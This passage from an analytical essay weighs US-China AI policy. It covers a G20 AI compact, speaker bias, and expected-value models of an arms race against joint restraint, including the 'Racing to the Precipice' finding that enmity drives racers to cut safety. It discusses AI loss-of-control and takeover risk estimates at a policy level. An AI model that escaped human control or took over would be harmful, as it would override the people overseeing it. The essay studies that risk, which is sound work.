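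The Compact addresses loss of control more than domination. Its first principle is that "AI does what we want", but the principles do not define "we". An American president or the CCP could keep AI under perfect human control, report every accident, and still use it to dictate to everyone else. Countries that fear domination would need more, such as a share in decisions about the most powerful models.

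Burnham also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. That principle suits a coalition of democracies, but China is a member of the G20, and Krasodomski (2026) writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both Washington and Beijing on board. Burnham may have to choose between the principle and China's agreement.

Britain has its own interests here. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham pitched Britain as an honest broker in September. A broker gains influence from a deal. Britain is also an American ally whose AI Security Institute tests Chinese models together with American officials, so Beijing may question its neutrality. But outside inspection can still be a good idea even if Britain isn't neutral.

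### When a speaker's interest matters

Nearly everyone in this argument has something to gain. American AI companies benefit when their government leaves them free to build and holds back their Chinese competitors. Chinese officials want better chips, and chip sellers want customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025, a few weeks after a new restriction had cost his company billions of dollars. If having an interest were enough to refute a claim, we would have to reject both Anthropic's view that the controls work and Huang's view that they don't.

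What matters is whether a speaker would have said the same thing if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the controls work:

- An independent expert would say they work 80% of the time if they do and 20% of the time if they don't. Hearing her say so should raise your estimate to 80%.
- A company that profits from the controls would say they work 95% of the time if they do and 85% of the time if they don't. Its word should raise your estimate only to about 53%.
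- A chip seller who loses money from the controls would admit that they work 20% of the time if they do and 1% of the time if they don't. That admission should raise your estimate to about 95%.

The numbers are invented, but they show that an interested speaker's claim is nearly worthless as evidence, not that it is evidence for the opposite. People who say "Anthropic would say that" and conclude that the controls must be useless are mistakenly treating the company's claim as evidence against the controls.

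The discount applies only to what we accept on the speaker's word. Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts comes from its own records, so the company's honesty matters there. Its figure for how often DeepSeek's model complied with malicious requests comes from a published government test, which readers can examine for themselves. Dismissing that figure because Anthropic profits from it would be a fallacy. Interest is still a reason to look for omissions, such as the missing account of the costs of controls, because a company can mislead people with true statements.

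Anthropic applies the discount to China, saying that the main people there who call the controls futile are officials and state media, who are probably trying to influence American policy. It puts more weight on Chinese executives who say that a chip shortage is holding them back. Their statements look like admissions against interest, but an executive may also be trying to persuade Beijing to let his company buy American chips. One executive Anthropic quotes called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge", and dismissed worries that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. That sounds partly like an appeal to his own government, which makes it weaker evidence.

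Critics of Anthropic sometimes misuse arguments about motive too. Jeffrey Ding remarks in ChinAI that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books may not be the right voice to complain about distillation. If the accusations were true, the complaint is hypocritical, but that doesn't affect whether Chinese companies are copying its models. Ding makes a better point when he writes that many people qualified to criticize the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to. A lack of expert criticism is therefore weak evidence that experts agree.

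A source's interests can also make a finding more credible, if the finding goes against them. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, founded the organization that publishes the Democracy Perception Index. He called America's decline "saddening" and had little reason to want that result.

### Swapping the countries

Bias towards one's own side is harder to notice than a financial interest. In Pew's 2025 survey, 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI, more than trusted the EU, the United States or China. That trust may be reasonable, since people know their own government better and may be able to vote it out. But a reader who finds the comparative-risk reply obvious should check whether it would still seem obvious to someone on the other side.

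Imagine that Chinese companies have the best models, and one of them publishes advice for Beijing. The company says that either China or America will shape the future of AI, and notes that America invaded Iraq, captured the president of Venezuela, and has a weakening democracy. Though it says it deeply respects the American people, it concludes that China should deny America advanced chips until America is two years behind.

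| Claim about the United States | The same claim about China | What could justify a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| A large American lead would make the world safer. | A large Chinese lead would make the world safer. | Evidence that one government would take fewer risks or start fewer wars |
| America will share the benefits once it is ahead. | China will share the benefits once it is ahead. | Something that lets other countries enforce the promise |
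| American courts and voters will restrain the president. | Other party leaders will restrain Xi. | The record of each kind of restraint |
| China's promises are worthless. | America's promises are worthless. | How often each has kept its agreements, including the Iran deal that Trump dropped |
| American companies want the lead for safety. | Chinese companies want the lead for safety. | Cases in which a company gave up money or power for safety |

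Most American readers will probably find the middle column less convincing than the first. For each claim, they should then try to name a difference between the countries that explains why. For courts and voters, they can point to Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic and to elections that have removed presidents, since China has nothing comparable. A difference is much harder to name for sharing the benefits, because neither country has offered other governments a way to enforce a promise to share them. If the only difference a reader can find is that one country feels like "us", the claim needs more support.

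The swap doesn't prove that the two governments are equally dangerous. A sentence about a firefighter can become absurd when it is about an arsonist because the two really are different, and Washington and Beijing also differ in real ways.

Critics of American power should try it too. Suppose the United States were eight months behind, called China's chip controls unfair, and asked for the United Nations to take charge of AI. Many of them would suspect that Washington only wanted time to catch up. If so, they need a reason to believe Beijing when it asks for the same thing.

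## Working the comparison through with numbers

Two people can agree about how each government would behave and still disagree about what Washington should do, because they weigh the same dangers differently. If they write their weights down as numbers, they can see which disagreements are big enough to change the decision, though not who is right.

Suppose Washington can either seek a lead from the start, or try joint restraint first and go back to racing if that fails. One way to compare the two policies is by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by how likely each is.

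### Putting both policies on one scale

Score a future led by the United States at 1 and loss of control at 0. A future led by the CCP scores *v*, and successful joint restraint scores *j*. Let *x* be the chance of losing control of AI in a race, and *q* the chance that the United States leads if people keep control. Then:

Value of a race = (1 − x) × [q + (1 − q) × v]

The part in square brackets is the average score if humans stay in charge. The part before it is the chance that they do.

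An attempt at restraint succeeds with chance *s*, and even then a smaller chance of losing control, *x′*, remains. If the attempt fails, a race follows, probably on worse terms for the United States. So:

Value of an attempt = s × (1 − x′) × j + (1 − s) × (value of the race after failure)

Here is one illustration with invented inputs. It sets v at 0.3 throughout.

- **Seeking a lead** (x = 0.2, q = 0.9): 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.744
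- **A failed attempt** (x = 0.25, q = 0.7): 0.75 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.593
- **A successful attempt** (x′ = 0.05, j = 0.9): 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855

Compared with seeking a lead, an attempt gains about 0.11 if it succeeds and loses about 0.15 if it fails. The attempt is therefore better only if its chance of success is above 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.11), or about 58%.

### Changing one premise at a time

The table changes one premise in each row and leaves the other inputs as they were.

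| Change | Seeking a lead | Failed attempt | Successful attempt | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.744 | 0.593 | 0.855 | 58% |
| CCP-led future less bad (v = 0.7) | 0.776 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 54% |
| Control harder to keep (x = 0.4, or 0.45 after failure) | 0.558 | 0.435 | 0.855 | 29% |
| Weaker American lead (q = 0.7, or 0.5 after failure) | 0.632 | 0.488 | 0.855 | 39% |
| Failure adds risk but costs no lead | 0.744 | 0.698 | 0.855 | 30% |
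| Failure costs no lead and adds no risk | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.855 | Any chance is enough |
| Restraint riskier (x′ = 0.15) | 0.744 | 0.593 | 0.765 | 88% |
| Restraint less valuable (j = 0.7) | 0.744 | 0.593 | 0.665 | No chance is enough |
| Restraint better than American leadership (j = 1.2) | 0.744 | 0.593 | 1.140 | 28% |

The hegemony critique affects this calculation mainly through j. Someone who thinks no country should dominate others may prefer a restrained world with several powers to one that America leads, and would set j above 1. A defender of seeking a lead who expects China to use a pause to catch up would set it lower. If j is below about 0.78, seeking a lead is better than even a restraint agreement that is certain to succeed.

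The row for a weaker lead matches a point in Lawfare that when two countries are near parity, both have to take the possibility of losing seriously, which makes the race worth less to each.

Estimates of x vary widely. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover between 7% and 75%, depending on how much effort and political support go into preventing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the plan for a pause until 2040 described earlier, is more pessimistic than the figures in the illustration. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that loss of control is more likely than not under current conditions, and that his own plan would still carry about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. If x is 0.55 in a race and 0.6 after failure, and x′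 is 0.15, an attempt needs only a 23% chance of success.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues think there is a 5% to 20% chance that something like their plan will happen. That estimate includes the futures in which nobody tries, so the chance that a serious attempt would succeed must be higher. It could be above 23%, even though the overall estimate looks too low to justify an attempt.

### What a failed attempt would cost

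The threshold depends heavily on what happens if an agreement collapses. Kokotajlo warns that chips would keep piling up during a pause, so a race that resumed afterwards could use 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before and would move even faster.

His team proposes making the buildup reversible. Each country would hold kill switches for the other's new data centers, or the two would build in third countries, where a rival could destroy the machines without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If this worked perfectly, both countries would return to roughly where they started if the agreement collapsed, and even a small chance of success would justify trying. But each government would have to let its rival switch off computers that its own economy had come to depend on.

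The timing of a collapse matters too. In the economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, China starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the United States stopped, because China makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. As computing power grows during the pause, the time a secret Chinese project would need falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. With the model's invented costs and payoffs, both countries would have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring cost half as much. A failure in the first few months would therefore probably reduce the US lead by less than a failure in the third year. The illustration averages over these cases with a single q of 0.7.

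### Why the gap between the regimes matters so little here

Most of the disagreement about the comparative-risk reply is over v, but v has one of the smallest effects in the table. An attempt would need a 59% chance of success if a CCP-led future were as bad as extinction (v = 0), and would still need 48% if it were as good as an American-led one (v = 1).

One reason is that a CCP-led future is fairly unlikely in the illustration, with a chance of 8% if Washington seeks a lead and about 22% after a failed attempt. Another is that a kinder view of the CCP has two effects that nearly cancel. If v rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the loss from a failed attempt is 0.09 instead of 0.15, which favors trying. But losing the race also becomes less bad, which makes seeking a lead more attractive and reduces the gain from a successful attempt from 0.11 to 0.08.

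Carla's support for the crash program depended on her values, because she estimated that the program would cut the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 24% to about 10%. Here the threshold varies only from 53% to 59% across her four sets of values.

If the American lead is shaky, thinking worse of the CCP can even strengthen the case for restraint. If q is 0.6 in a race and 0.4 after failure, lowering v from 0.7 to 0.3 reduces the threshold from 37% to 34%, because a successful agreement would remove a large chance of Chinese dominance.

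A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a related point with a different model. If both countries have stopped, neither can lose the race, so a government tempted to cheat has to weigh only the prize for winning against the risk of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, cheating is not worth it once the chance of disaster is above 10%. The harm from losing does not affect that threshold, but it does affect how sure each government needs to be that the other has stopped.

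The difference between the regimes matters far more if the alternative to seeking a lead is for the United States to stop alone. Suppose it stopped, China was then certain to lead, and the chance of losing control fell to 15%. The result would be worth 0.85 × v, which is only 0.26 if v is 0.3. Stopping alone would beat seeking a lead only if v were above about 0.94. The comparative-risk reply was made for this choice, and on these numbers it is right unless Chinese leadership would be almost as good as American leadership.

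They also matter more if restraint only postpones the contest. Then j depends on v, because the CCP might lead after the pause. Suppose the United States has a six-in-seven chance of leading when the pause ends, which gives the original j of 0.9 when v is 0.3. The required chance of success is then 67% if v is 0 and 41% if v is 0.7. The value of losing also has a large effect in the model by Roussel and colleagues. If the loser got 30 points instead of 0, two equal rivals would keep to a mutual pause if loss of control scored about -81 or lower, instead of -159 or lower.

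### How fear of losing makes a race more dangerous

So far x has been a fixed number, but the chance of losing control depends partly on how much care the racers take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how racers might decide how much care to take.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precaution level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

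A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. An American team that scored a CCP-led future at 0.3 would have an enmity of 0.7.

Suppose two teams take equal precautions and know nothing about either team's capability. If one team cuts its precautions slightly, it becomes a little more likely to win, which matters more to it the more it dislikes the idea of its rival winning. The cut also slightly raises the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. If enmity is high enough, the gain outweighs that added risk. The other team reasons the same way, so both keep cutting until the risk added by another cut would outweigh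 the gain. Each team is then as likely to win as it was at the start, but whoever wins has taken fewer precautions.

With *n* teams, precautions end up at μ ÷ (e × n), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. μ is the range of possible capabilities, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams when μ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

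| Value of a rival's victory | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 29% | 54% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 67% |

In the third row, when neither team has any information, a payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, gives each team an expected score of 0.46. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.65, so fear of the other side's victory has made both worse off. More competitors raise the chances of disaster in that row, to 71% and 76% with five teams instead of two.

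The last column is higher because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Its precautions equal its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. With an enmity of 0.7, a lead of 0.35 allows precautions of 0.5, and a lead of 0.7 allows complete safety. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead leaves room for care. But by the same formula, a leader that fears its rival more needs a larger lead to be equally careful.

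Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which governments see coming second as infinitely bad, and concludes that they would rationally dismantle their safeguards to go faster. Rendall and colleagues make the milder prediction that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

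In the earlier calculation, lowering v from 0.3 to 0 with x fixed raised the threshold only from 58% to 59%. But suppose enmity led both governments to see defeat as intolerable, and their haste raised the chance of losing control to 40% in a race and 45% after a failed attempt. The threshold would then fall to 33%. So the belief that the other side's victory would be a catastrophe can strengthen the case for restraint if it makes leaders rush. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought that an American lead meant their destruction, they would cut back on safety just as much as if they were right.

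A newer model separates the effect of wanting to win from another cause of haste, which is that each racer bears only part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies that go from AI that automates programming to AI better than any human expert in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The pace that would be best for all three together takes 69 months and cuts that chance to 4%. Removing the prize for arriving first closes more than 90% of the gap between the two risks. It closes less if the companies are first made to account for all the danger they create, and averaging the results from the two orders attributes about 65% of the gap to the prize. The inputs describe an imagined scenario. Also, the companies compete for customers, while countries that fear domination might care even more about winning.

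### The limits of both models

An expected-value calculation, unlike the racing game by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The difference between 54% and 58% is therefore much too small to be informative when all the inputs are guesses. The difference between 58% and 29% is more informative, but only if there is a reason to choose one value of x over the other.

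The comparison also leaves out a third policy, in which the United States gets a lead and then uses it for safety. This policy does surprisingly well in the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*. There, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. If lead-seeking worked like this, and using the lead for safety reduced x to 0.1 and q to 0.8, an attempt at restraint would need a 69% chance of success instead of 58%.

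However, those results assume that the first country to finish also makes the world safe from the other's AI. With a 24-month mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if that assumption holds, but 79% if the second country carries on and can still cause a disaster. The leader would also have to be willing to stop, and a solo pause much longer than 12 months would let its rival overtake it.

Both the expected-value comparison and *Racing to the Precipice* also treat a contest that would last for years as a single decision, although each government can watch what the other does and respond. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American-Chinese race as a series of interactions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances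 at a steady pace. If the companies are level, both pause when their AI is only a little ahead of what is safe, but race when it is far ahead. This suggests that the chance of agreeing to stop may shrink as the danger grows.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are safest when they know nothing about one another, but this finding can also reverse when racers can respond to each other. Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder to keep going slowly. The two results are compatible. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Governments that can respond to each other can also use such information to check that the other side is still holding back, so the case for inspections depends on there being an agreement for them to support.

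Finally, the inputs may move together. If new evidence convinced both governments that AI was harder to control, x would rise, and s might rise too because each government would have more reason to want a deal. Doubling x alone cut the threshold from 58% to 29%, and a rise in s would make an attempt even more attractive. If only Washington were convinced, s might hardly change.
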